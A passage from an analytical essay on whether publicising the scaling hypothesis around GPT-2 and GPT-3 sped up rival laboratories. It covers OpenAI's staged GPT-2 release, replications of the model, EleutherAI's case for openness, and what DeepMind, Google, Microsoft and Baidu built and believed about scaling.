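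The other quotation is from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. He recalled that machine learning researchers once did not believe that large neural networks could be trained. The ideas existed, he said, but the field lacked data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work: "And so that was the missing piece." Sutskever was describing an earlier stage of the field, since he mentioned supervised data (examples that people have labelled), which GPT-3 did not need. Gwern applied the remark to 2020, arguing that OpenAI's competitors had the money and the hardware and lacked only the courage of their convictions.

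Together, the quotations make a serious case for discretion. If rivals lack only conviction, whoever supplies it gives away the most valuable thing left. Some forum members later reasoned similarly when they objected to circulating one of Gwern's comments.

But the explosion over Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb would work. In 2020, GPT-3 showed only what one large model could do, and general intelligence remained an extrapolation. nostalgebraist read the GPT-3 paper and came away disappointed, a reaction no physicist could have had to Hiroshima. An essay is weaker still, because it can only redescribe evidence that readers may interpret differently. A reader who remains unsure whether the problem has an answer doesn't get the 50% head start that Wiener described.

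Even for the bomb, the figure is only an impression. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which fits Wiener's forecast. But Soviet spies had also obtained design information from Los Alamos, so the case can't show how much just knowing that a bomb was possible helped.

Two differences make the analogy more worrying for scaling. The American government kept many details of the bomb's design secret, whereas OpenAI had published the general design of its models, so a competitor with enough computing power had fewer technical problems left to solve. A competitor could also check the claim by testing a scaling law on small models, whereas nobody can find out whether an atomic bomb would work by setting off a thousandth of one. An essay therefore only has to make a small test seem worthwhile to a research director, and the laboratory's own results might then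 convince the director that scaling leads to general intelligence.

Gwern expected little reaction, writing in the essay's introduction that the hypothesis was so unpopular that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Later in the essay, Gwern asks whether GPT-3 will start an arms race in which far larger models, trained on text, video and robotics together, come to seem ordinary. A note dated October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." That judgement is about GPT-3, and nobody has shown that the essay itself contributed.

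### GPT-2, the first trial

OpenAI had faced a practical version of this problem more than a year earlier. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a technical paper, test scores, selected samples and a much smaller model, but withheld the full trained model, the dataset and the training code. It said it was worried that people might misuse the model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI was trying to avoid a race with other laboratories.

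In terms of the table above, OpenAI withheld the finished product and part of the method, but released the idea and the evidence. This makes sense as a precaution against spammers, who want a working model and don't care why it works. It is nearly the opposite of what would hold back Google, which could build its own model and needed only a reason to. OpenAI itself wrote that nobody could control research in this area without slowing AI as a whole. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

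MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision. It acknowledged the comparison with Photoshop but argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

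The digital-rights group EFF argued against secrecy because it feared that other large companies would follow OpenAI's example and turn research into something like an arms race between corporate giants. EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which refers to security researchers keeping quiet about a software flaw while its maker fixes it. The analogy is strained because no patch could stop people from believing fake text.

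Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give OpenAI's own account of what followed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months:

| 2019 | Largest model released | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the dataset |
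| August | 774 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet released a full-size model. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as OpenAI's largest.

Connor Leahy, then a student at the Technical University of Munich and later a co-founder of EleutherAI, was nearly the first to release a replica of GPT-2. In June he trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using computing time provided by Google. According to his *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, this took about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July and asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him otherwise. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff didn't change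 his mind, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. Leahy still stood by most of his original case, but he had come to think that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. By this reasoning, withholding GPT-2 was useful practice even if the secret couldn't be kept.

In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy reported that his model was much worse than OpenAI's, so he was giving up less than he had thought. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and his model had 109. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the figures were 18.7 and 43.8. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He had known that such a model was possible, had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper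 as closely as he could, but differences in training settings had spoiled the result. Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix, but he did not go on to fix them.

In August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models succeeded in replicating the full GPT-2 model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they trained the replica with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it. OpenAI had not published its dataset, so the students rebuilt one from links that Reddit users had voted for. They tried several times to get details from GPT-2's developers, without success. Their model still reached similar perplexities to GPT-2 on most tests. They justified the release by arguing that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written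 text.

The Brown team had a great advantage over Leahy because they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept its training settings almost unchanged. Grover's open code largely made up for OpenAI withholding its own training code. The comparison is informal, since the teams also differed in skill and luck. Still, it suggests that the half of the journey Wiener left out can take real work, but becomes easy once anyone publishes a good method for something similar.

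It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage of the original announcement. This discussion had declined by mid-May. If they were right about the cause, OpenAI had created a small attention hazard by publicly calling its model dangerous. They couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with a successful policy and with a model too weak to do much damage.

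The trial provides less evidence about keeping an idea quiet, because OpenAI never tried that. Solaiman and colleagues do admit that before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would develop similar systems, or how soon. Even afterwards, it could seldom find out how far a replication had got. An organisation in that position can't tell whether it is revealing a secret or repeating what its rivals already know.

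Any cost barrier was temporary. By June 2024, a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), an entry on Simon Willison's blog. The entry quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the 2019 decision and later moved to Anthropic. Clark compares forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still badly wrong about when.

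### "The only secret was that it was possible"

In 2021 EleutherAI, Leahy's new group, applied Wiener's argument to GPT-3 and drew the opposite practical conclusion. Its blog post explained why it intended to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. The group argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release had happened the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It wrote that "the only secret was that it was possible." Well-funded actors could now buy the capability, and OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best. EleutherAI also expected a tiny fraction of dangerous actors to do nearly all the harm. It thought nobody could keep the technology from them, so withholding a model would mostly hinder everyone else.

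EleutherAI also argued that some safety research requires access to the model itself, particularly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. Because GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, the group was confident that models of its size could not end the world, and it wanted researchers to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. It also regarded disinformation as a problem that existed with or without language models. It embraced the comparison with Photoshop that The Gradient had found too comforting, calling these models a "Photoshop for text" and arguing that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning the software.

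EleutherAI's 99% figure is rhetorical, and the group offered no calculation for it. As evidence that others could do the same, it listed six large models, but two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper. Companies were therefore already enlarging language models without the paper's help, which weakens the claim that it revealed the secret. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its largest model in 2021, GPT-J, was about a twenty-ninth the size of GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, the first model of GPT-3's size whose parameters outside researchers could obtain, did not appear until May 2022.

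Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, looked at nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that access to computing power was a significant barrier to building them. Open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3's abilities sped up the work. This supports a limited form of Wiener's claim. News that something works helps imitators, but mainly those who can already afford to imitate, which in 2020 meant a small number of companies and governments.

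EleutherAI's argument is also a case against openness at an earlier stage. If publishing the paper did nearly all the damage, OpenAI could have prevented much of it by not publishing. EleutherAI was defending the release of a copy after the original had become public. It ruled out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

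Leo Gao, another EleutherAI founder, applied similar reasoning to discussing scaling. *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*, which he posted to LessWrong on 2 June 2021, describes a scenario in which the loss keeps falling along its predicted curve and scale alone turns out to be enough. Gao says he had considered whether discussing the implications of scaling laws might be an information hazard, but thinks "that ship sailed the moment the GPT-3 paper went live". He adds that a race for parameters had been under way for some time, and that his post would not noticeably increase anyone's desire to scale.

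The first of those reasons isn't enough by itself. Bostrom calls it a mistake to think that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public, since more discussion makes the idea more prominent. Gao's second reason is stronger because it concerns whether companies are already convinced. If several are already paying for enormous models, one more forum post is unlikely to change their plans. That was a fair description by June 2021, when large models had been announced in the United States, China and South Korea. Whether it was also true in the summer of 2020, when Gwern was writing, depends on what Google and DeepMind believed at the time and what they had already begun to build.

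## The 2020 claim that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling

On 27 July 2020 Andy Jones published a LessWrong post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, warning that GPT-3 could set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. One commenter asked why Google and DeepMind hadn't already trained such a model privately, since Google's researchers had invented the transformer, GPT-2 had caused a public commotion more than a year earlier, and the people at both companies "aren't stupid". The commenter suggested that a laboratory close to AGI might keep quiet for safety and for profit, or that engineers might have to train a hundred billion parameters before they could learn to train a trillion.

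Gwern replied that the two laboratories had no such model because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. In *July 2020 News*, Gwern (2020) mentions considerably expanding the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that month, and the essay now contains most of the comment almost word for word.

### Gwern's answer

In Gwern's account, Google Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term to spend heavily on a speculation about general intelligence. Gwern granted that the group around Quoc Le, a Google Brain researcher, occasionally did something surprising. Google Brain might also experiment with a very large system such as the translation model GShard, but mostly because it expected to use something similar in Google Translate.

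Gwern thought that DeepMind's leaders, particularly its co-founder Demis Hassabis, had a rival theory, in which they would reach AGI by replicating the brain one module at a time. Each module would be huge by the standards of 2020, but researchers would still have to invent and tune it, and nothing very surprising would happen until they put the modules together. Gwern wasn't sure that Shane Legg, another co-founder, agreed. DeepMind's research seemed to fit the theory. It drew heavily on neuroscience, moved from Atari games to three-dimensional mazes, and produced elaborate systems such as Agent57, an Atari player that combined many separate techniques. When DeepMind did find a design that scaled, as with AlphaZero for board games and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, it was willing to spend money on it. Gwern guessed that the programme had another decade or two to run. In his view,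 DeepMind was in no hurry because it thought no competitor could match its talent and private code.

OpenAI could not win that contest because it had neither Google's steady money nor DeepMind's headcount. So, like a start-up, it bet on an important truth that its rivals did not accept. If simple methods kept improving with size, each impressive model would attract the money for a larger one. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives this as the reason OpenAI added a for-profit arm. If the bet failed, OpenAI would lose little, since it would have been behind its rivals anyway.

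Gwern thought that competitors could copy the approach fairly easily, though with more tweaking than people expect. The cost was trivial compared with what Google's parent company had already spent on AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Waymo's driverless cars. Competitors lacked conviction, and Gwern expected that to continue "until it's too late". As evidence, Gwern cited the criticism of each of OpenAI's scaling results since GPT-1. Gwern thought most researchers would tweet that GPT-3 proved scaling a dead end rather than admit that years of clever work had led nowhere and start budgeting tens of millions for compute.

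### Knowing, believing and paying

Believing in scaling could mean several things for a company with thousands of employees. Its researchers might have read the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers and accepted the measurements. Its leaders might extrapolate the trend and expect it to lead to general intelligence. Or the company might commit money to a much larger model.

A company can spend heavily on training without believing in scaling. In a LessWrong exchange collected under *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, Jones guessed that Tesla was spending well over $10 million on each training run for its self-driving software. Gwern answered that Tesla relied mainly on supervised learning from images collected by its cars, and that this approach seemed to have nothing to do with plans for AGI.

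Gwern claimed that Google and DeepMind did not believe the extrapolation from the scaling results. The comment lists both laboratories among the "usual suspects" in scaling research, together with Microsoft, Nvidia, Facebook and EleutherAI, and doesn't suggest that their researchers were unaware of the results. But much of the evidence concerns money, or the opinions of people who worked at neither laboratory.

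| Gwern's evidence | What it bears on | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's brain-inspired research | Belief | A laboratory can pursue several routes at once |
| Scorn for scaling among researchers on Twitter | Belief, but mostly other people's | Researchers who tweet don't set Google's budgets |
| Google Brain's work on GShard | Money | Google wanted a better translator and also expected more from scale |
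| No new dense model above 17 billion parameters by October 2020 | Money | Too little time, or secrecy |

The evidence about DeepMind's research is the most relevant of these. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes DeepMind's view with a quoted phrase about compute as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". On that view, compute helps researchers find the missing ideas but doesn't make those ideas unnecessary. The essay also notes that GPT-3 took only about twice the estimated training compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, so expense alone can't explain why DeepMind had built no large language model.

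### The 152-day count

Gwern's comment ended by suggesting that readers watch whether organisations other than those already scaling would start to do so. The essay reports that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, nobody else had come near its size. No new dense model had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's older Turing-NLG.

In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, the silence of OpenAI's rivals was only weak evidence that they remained unconvinced. If they had been waiting only for proof, GPT-3 had provided it, but they had had little time to act on it. OpenAI believed in scaling and still took fifteen months to get from announcing GPT-2 to describing GPT-3. A rival that changed its mind on the day the GPT-3 paper came out and worked at the same speed would have had nothing to show until about the end of August 2021. An outsider in October 2020 would therefore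 have seen much the same thing whether or not Google had been convinced.

The count also does not separate believers from sceptics, since OpenAI itself announced no larger language model in those 152 days. Neither did Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and, according to the essay, had scaled its training software to a trillion parameters.

Another difficulty is Gwern's own rule of thumb that a newly released research paper is more than six months behind the best unpublished work. The footnote that gives this rule may have been written after 2020. If the rule is right, nobody could have learned from papers published by October what Google had started training in June.

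### Was Google scaling already?

The most concrete reply to Gwern was about T5, a Google language model from 2019. A commenter pointed out that Google Brain had built this transformer, which was about eight times larger than GPT-2, in only half a year and had concluded that model size was a key component of progress. The commenter would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model from Google before the end of 2020. When asked about the size of Google's translation networks, someone else said the best system had recently reached 600 billion parameters. This was GShard, which had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

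Gwern left GShard out of the count because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one input. Adding parameters this way takes little compute, and Gwern compared such a model to a few hundred shallow models glued together, which probably don't learn the same interesting things as a dense model of the same nominal size. This is a reasonable objection to comparing GShard's abilities with GPT-3's, but a less convincing reason to ignore GShard when judging what Google thought, because people who saw no value in size would not have built it.

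T5 raises a different problem, because Gwern's essay lists it, along with Google's Meena and GPipe, among the models whose results had suggested before GPT-3 that the scaling curves were starting to bend. Gwern had therefore seen Google's results and developed doubts about scaling much like those the comment criticized Google for having.

Gwern had been more forgiving a week earlier. In a comment that Jones copied into the thread, Gwern called the scaling view an "extreme fringe lunatic theory" that had turned out to be correct, and asked whether everyone else had been wrong for good reasons, like the Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the sun.

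### Were the executives arguing about it?

Replying to someone who didn't want Gwern's comment to spread, Jones wrote that any technology executive would ask why a competitor had a transformative capability that their own company lacked. Jones doubted that Google's managers could have missed this question, and would have been very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind weren't already fighting about their long-term view of AI.

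Another commenter replied that having the thought proves little. A carmaker could have decided at any time in the previous fifteen years that the future was electric, yet the traditional carmakers had been slow to switch. Gwern agreed, saying that nobody had seriously doubted petrol was on its way out, but the companies had placed the change far enough in the future that a minor research programme would do for now.

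The comparison doesn't match Gwern's original claim, though. The carmakers believed the extrapolation but didn't commit the money, whereas Gwern claimed that Google and DeepMind didn't believe it. Anyone deciding whether to speak publicly would want to know which was true of Google and DeepMind, since an essay can do little to change a company that already agrees but is held back by habit and existing products.

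Neither Jones nor Gwern cited anyone inside either laboratory, and impressions of the wider field differed. Gwern saw disdain for scaling all over Twitter. The person who curated Jones's post on LessWrong thought its outlook was reasonably common among people in machine learning.

### Perhaps Google was right

One commenter asked whether there was a better than 30% chance that Google's caution would prove correct over the next five years or so. Applying massive scale to the algorithms of 1997 would have improved them without making them economically useful, and the same might be true of the algorithms of 2020. A self-driving car would be valuable, but if training one cost $20 billion and competitors eventually caught up, the company that paid might not earn the money back in time.

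Jones accepted the 30% but thought a company would still be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology. The arithmetic supports Jones, since a billion-dollar bet with a 70% chance of success breaks even if the winner keeps only about $1.4 billion, or 0.14% of a trillion, and competitors take the rest.

The 70% is the argument's weak point, because Google could be wrong about larger models without those models being worth a trillion dollars. They might only be useful enough to justify their cost, or sell well for a few years. Someone who assigns the whole 70% to a world-changing technology has already accepted the extrapolation that Google supposedly doubted.

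Others questioned the business case. One commenter couldn't see what Google would do with GPT-3, which was probably much more expensive to run than the system that predicts text in Gmail. Somebody at Google would have to approve spending $15 million, and the company might sensibly be looking for better architectures first. Gwern answered that GPT-3 could condense web pages and advertisements into numerical summaries for Google's search and advertising systems, where better summaries ought to be worth billions. Another commenter noted that Google already used its much smaller BERT in search. GPT-3's value to Google therefore depended on how much it would improve on BERT, and nobody in the thread had a figure for that.

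Some people also had technical doubts about scaling. Another contributor to *Are we in an AI overhang?* thought that returns on investment in AI shrank beyond a certain point, because progress depended on specific breakthroughs, and guessed that companies weren't scaling because they couldn't yet. Someone else pointed out that GPT-3's training compute was already close to where Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down. Gwern replied that the breakdown might come anywhere from about 10,000 to a million petaflop/s-days, and probably towards the upper end, since GPT-3 was still right on the curve. But the margin of error that Kaplan and colleagues gave was wide enough to include GPT-3 at the lower end. A careful manager at Google could have read the same paper as Gwern and decided against paying for a model a hundred times larger.

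### Would a secret project have looked any different?

The original commenter had suggested that Google might be hiding a large model. Gwern could not rule this out, and wrote in the essay only that, "as far as I can tell", nothing equivalent to a GPT-4 was under way at DeepMind or Google Brain.

The best evidence against deliberate secrecy was that Google kept publishing work such as T5 and GShard. A company trying to hide its interest in scale would probably not have announced a model with 600 billion parameters. The publications don't rule out an ordinary research project that nobody had finished or written up.

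### Would anyone scale without believing?

In August 2020, while discussing whether OpenAI's work made AI more dangerous, LessWrong users Adam Shimi and Veedrac argued over what would follow if Gwern was right. Veedrac doubted that stopping that work would delay larger models for long, because models had been growing without OpenAI's help, hardware was getting cheaper, and other companies could see that bigger models worked better.

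Shimi answered that Gwern's comment, taken at face value, meant nobody else with the resources was interested. Without OpenAI, Shimi argued, vastly larger models would probably not have appeared for years, and anyone who disagreed should show where Gwern was wrong.

Veedrac didn't think that was necessary. Gwern had said only that the other companies would not bet on scale as a path to AGI. They could still enlarge their models for ordinary commercial reasons, and they didn't need a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million on a model. Nvidia had trained Megatron-LM practically as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. Because OpenAI believed in scaling, it could take one large step where the others would advance a paper at a time. Veedrac estimated the difference at a few years at most.

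Another participant objected that a few years would decide who got there first and, if AGI was close, were a large part of the time remaining. In the same comment, the participant proposed that scaling research needs some combination of resources and fanaticism, so people with less of one need more of the other. Large neural networks for image recognition had been an obvious commercial opportunity for years, and many companies could have afforded them. But the breakthrough came only in 2012, with a network called AlexNet, when the hardware had become cheap enough for a graduate student.

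One respondent pointed out that it is hard to be fanatical without results. By 2020 neural networks had plenty of successes, so companies needed much less faith to invest in them than before AlexNet. The respondent accepted that a delay of a few years could change who owned the first AGI, but doubted that it would give alignment researchers enough extra time to matter much.

Veedrac was right that companies might scale models even if they didn't believe the hypothesis. Google had already scaled T5 and GShard for other reasons. But the commercial argument is strongest while models are cheap. A company might spend $5 million to improve its products but need a much bolder theory to justify spending $1 billion. This would make Shimi's conclusion more plausible as models become more expensive, unless each one earns enough to pay for the next.

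### How far the evidence went in 2020

Gwern's claim was more convincing about DeepMind than about Google Brain. DeepMind had a visible research programme built on a different idea of how to reach AGI, and had used large amounts of compute on it while publishing no language model comparable to GPT-3. A reader in October 2020 could reasonably have thought that DeepMind's leaders probably rejected the strong scaling hypothesis. But Legg's view was uncertain, which mattered because one convinced co-founder might be enough to start a project.

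For Google Brain, the public record showed people who knew the results and had money for very large models. It didn't show whether they expected those models to lead to general intelligence. Gwern inferred that they didn't from the practical uses Google had for its systems, but a company can sell a translator and hope for more. The flat statement that neither laboratory had a large model in progress went further than any outsider's evidence could support. (In 2022 Gwern wrote that both had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, which fits either early disbelief or early work that outsiders couldn't see.)

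Of Gwern's claims, the prediction that rivals would refuse to change course until it was too late had the least support. In the same comment, he described DeepMind as willing to pay for scale once somebody had found a design that scaled. GPT-3 had just shown that the transformer was such a design.

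## What the laboratories knew and were building

On 26 October 2020 Gwern counted 152 days without a rival to GPT-3. By the end of November, DeepMind had collected the web pages for training a larger model, but it published nothing about the model for another year. The datasets, dates and parameter counts from training runs have since settled some of what people could only guess at in 2020, though they are better evidence of what laboratories spent than of what their staff believed. The evidence for what staff expected consists of a few documents from the time and many interviews given years later.

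### DeepMind

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 times GPT-3's training compute. The paper came out in December 2021, but its model card, a standard form describing a model's origin and uses, dates the model to December 2020. That date fits the paper's description of the training data, which DeepMind gathered over several months of 2020, taking web pages and code in November and using a copy of Wikipedia from October.

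Even if training only began in December 2020, DeepMind had decided to pay for a model larger than GPT-3 within about six months of the GPT-3 paper. Gwern's statement that nothing of the kind was under way there may have been true in July, but by the October count it was either wrong or about to be. The prediction that DeepMind would hold out until it was too late was wrong.

Gwern revised the claim in 2022, when a commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked for an update. Gwern wrote that DeepMind's move towards scaling had "happened fairly quickly", judging by when Gopher had apparently started, and that Google Brain's had been "maybe somewhat slower". Gwern did not find this very surprising, given how many results had followed GPT-3. The update is hard to reconcile with the original comment, which described both laboratories as too hidebound to admit their mistake in time.

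Training Gopher didn't commit DeepMind to the strong scaling hypothesis. Rae and colleagues call language models "an ingredient towards intelligence", and the model card's intended uses include research on how strong language models could contribute to AGI. Demis Hassabis, whose name is on the paper, could have agreed with this and still planned to build a mind one module at a time. Shane Legg's view is a little clearer than it was in 2020, since a later commenter in the same thread reported that he gave even odds of AGI by 2030. But that forecast doesn't show how he expected AGI to be built.

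Gopher's results also gave DeepMind some reason for caution. Gopher beat earlier language models on roughly 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible, but scale helped much less with logic and mathematics than with reading comprehension and fact-checking. When Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size, Gopher's loss was noticeably higher than the trend from smaller models in the same family predicted. They wrote that either the model needed more training or the trend itself was bending. DeepMind's later work on Chinchilla points to the first explanation, but a sceptic at DeepMind in early 2021 would not have known that.

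The paper also shows how hard it was to copy GPT-3. Gopher's parameters and the running totals that training needs took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory, while each core of Google's chips had 16 gibibytes, so the engineers had to divide the model among many chips. A training method that uses less memory worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters but became unstable at 7.1 billion. To save space, the engineers stored Gopher's parameters at low numerical precision, and they found out afterwards that rounding had erased many of the small adjustments made during training, which had hurt the model. DeepMind had some of the best engineers in the field and practically unlimited access to Google's hardware, and it still learned these things through trial and error. Its experience lends some support to the commenter who suspected in 2020 that people must train a hundred billion parameters before they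 can train a trillion.

### Google Brain

Google's interest in large language models predates OpenAI. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research in 2020, writes on his staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that in 2007 he worked on language models with 300 billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens, and that they significantly improved translation. These were n-gram models, which are essentially enormous tables of how often short sequences of words occur. Rae and colleagues explain that such tables become inefficient as the sequences get longer, so the models can't use much context. Their parameter count is therefore not comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion. But Dean had seen that more text and a bigger model could improve a product thirteen years before LessWrong users asked whether Google understood this.

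Google Brain also had evidence that lower loss brings better abilities. On 28 January 2020, the same month OpenAI published its scaling laws, it presented Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about anything, as 9to5Google's *Google working on human-like chatbots that contextually respond to anything* (2020) reported. The Google team scored chatbots on whether their replies were sensible and specific. Meena got 79% and the next best system 56%, according to *Toward Open-Domain Chatbots*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The team had built Meena in several sizes, and versions with lower perplexity tended to score higher. This is the second of the four claims in the scaling hypothesis, at least for conversation, and Google published it four months before GPT-3.

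At least one senior Google researcher, Noam Shazeer, seems to have drawn large conclusions from the company's work on scale. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, contributed to much of that work. Slides for a talk by Shazeer (2025) list T5 and Meena among his projects and explain Mesh-TensorFlow, a tool for splitting one transformer across many chips. Google Research's list of his papers, *Noam Shazeer*, includes GShard. In 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that he had written an internal memo, "Meena Eats the World", which predicted that language models would become part of most of daily life and take up most of the world's computing. His slides include the heading "I Told You So" after they jump forward to 2025.

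A second-hand report and a heading written in hindsight are weak evidence of what Shazeer thought in 2020, and they do not show who listened to him. They still count against Gwern's unqualified statement that Google Brain did not believe in scaling. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers can include someone who is convinced of scaling and still decline to act on it, and outsiders cannot distinguish that from disbelief.

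Google also built large models, mostly by a cheaper route than OpenAI's. T5 had 11 billion parameters in 2019. GShard followed in 2020, and the Switch Transformer passed a trillion parameters in January 2021, but both were mixture-of-experts models. In 2022 Gwern still thought these had been a distraction, and contrasted Google Brain's slower pace with Dean's long enthusiasm for scale. But in a 2025 note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that the best mixture-of-experts models of that year were state of the art, though they had hardly anything in common with the Switch Transformer.

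In 2021 Google also built dense models of roughly GPT-3's size, including FLAN and LaMDA, the successor to Meena. Language models were already important to the company by then. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru said that Google had forced her out as co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described such models as "key to Google's business". That is a journalist's phrase, and it is at least as consistent with Google using language models to improve search as with Google expecting them to become generally intelligent.

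### Microsoft

The best evidence of what any executive thought comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, because he wrote it down at the time. He emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, and the email became public, with long passages blacked out, as an exhibit in the American government's antitrust case against Google. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he admits that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over which system could pull off the most impressive "game-playing stunt", and he calls that a mistake. He began to take them seriously when they applied the same infrastructure to language, and when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft he "got very, very worried".

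Google had published the design of BERT-large, its language model with 340 million parameters, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its computing infrastructure wasn't up to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so Scott reckoned that Google had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. He could see the results in Google's products. Google Search had just jumped ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". Microsoft's deep learning teams were very small, and he put the company several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

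Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day and wrote that the email explained "why I want us to do this", presumably meaning backing OpenAI. Confino (2024), in *Fortune*, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal and Scott had supplied the reasons.

A year later Andy Jones guessed that any technology executive would ask why a competitor had a capability that their own company lacked. Scott had already asked that in writing, although the competitor was Google. He doesn't mention general intelligence or extrapolate a curve in the public parts of the email. He admires the ambition of the three laboratories and describes how it shaped everything they built, from chips to data centres, but he worries about search, email and slow infrastructure. Microsoft therefore seems to have paid for scale without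 holding the scaling hypothesis, as Veedrac argued companies would.

Scott's email could support either side of the dispute over publicity. Someone who thought one more essay was harmless could point out that a published model and a rival's better products had alarmed Microsoft more than a year before Gwern's essay appeared. Someone who feared a race could answer that a model with a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters was enough to take Scott from dismissing the field to being very worried.

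Microsoft caught up quickly once it decided to. By early 2020 it had Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the BERT copy it had struggled with. In 2021 it worked with Nvidia to build Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters.

### Baidu

Baidu researchers measured the scaling trend in 2017, but this was not enough to make the company build the first model like GPT-3. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about fifty GPU-years of computing (fifty graphics chips running for a year) for experiments in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They divided each dataset into subsets that roughly doubled in size and looked for the best model for each one. In all four fields, error fell as a power law as the amount of training data grew.

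For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.066. Doubling the text cut the loss by a little over 4%, and halving the loss would have taken about 39,000 times as much text. Two quite different kinds of network gave almost exactly the same exponent. Better designs lowered the whole curve, but the Baidu team found nothing that made it steeper. The team published these results more than two years before OpenAI's scaling laws, and did not test the transformer.

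Hestness and colleagues described the search for better designs as dependent on "unreliable epiphany" and recommended more data and computation as a lower-risk complement. In many real settings, they wrote, enlarging the dataset and the model was likely to improve accuracy predictably. But they took the small exponents for language mainly as a sign that language models would need far more data to get much better, and they hoped that somebody would find a way to beat the power law. They wanted better products, whereas a reader at OpenAI could see in the same curve a way to reach general intelligence that required only money.

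Baidu announced its first language model of GPT-3's size, Ernie 3.0 Titan, in late 2021, about four years after publishing the measurements.

### OpenAI

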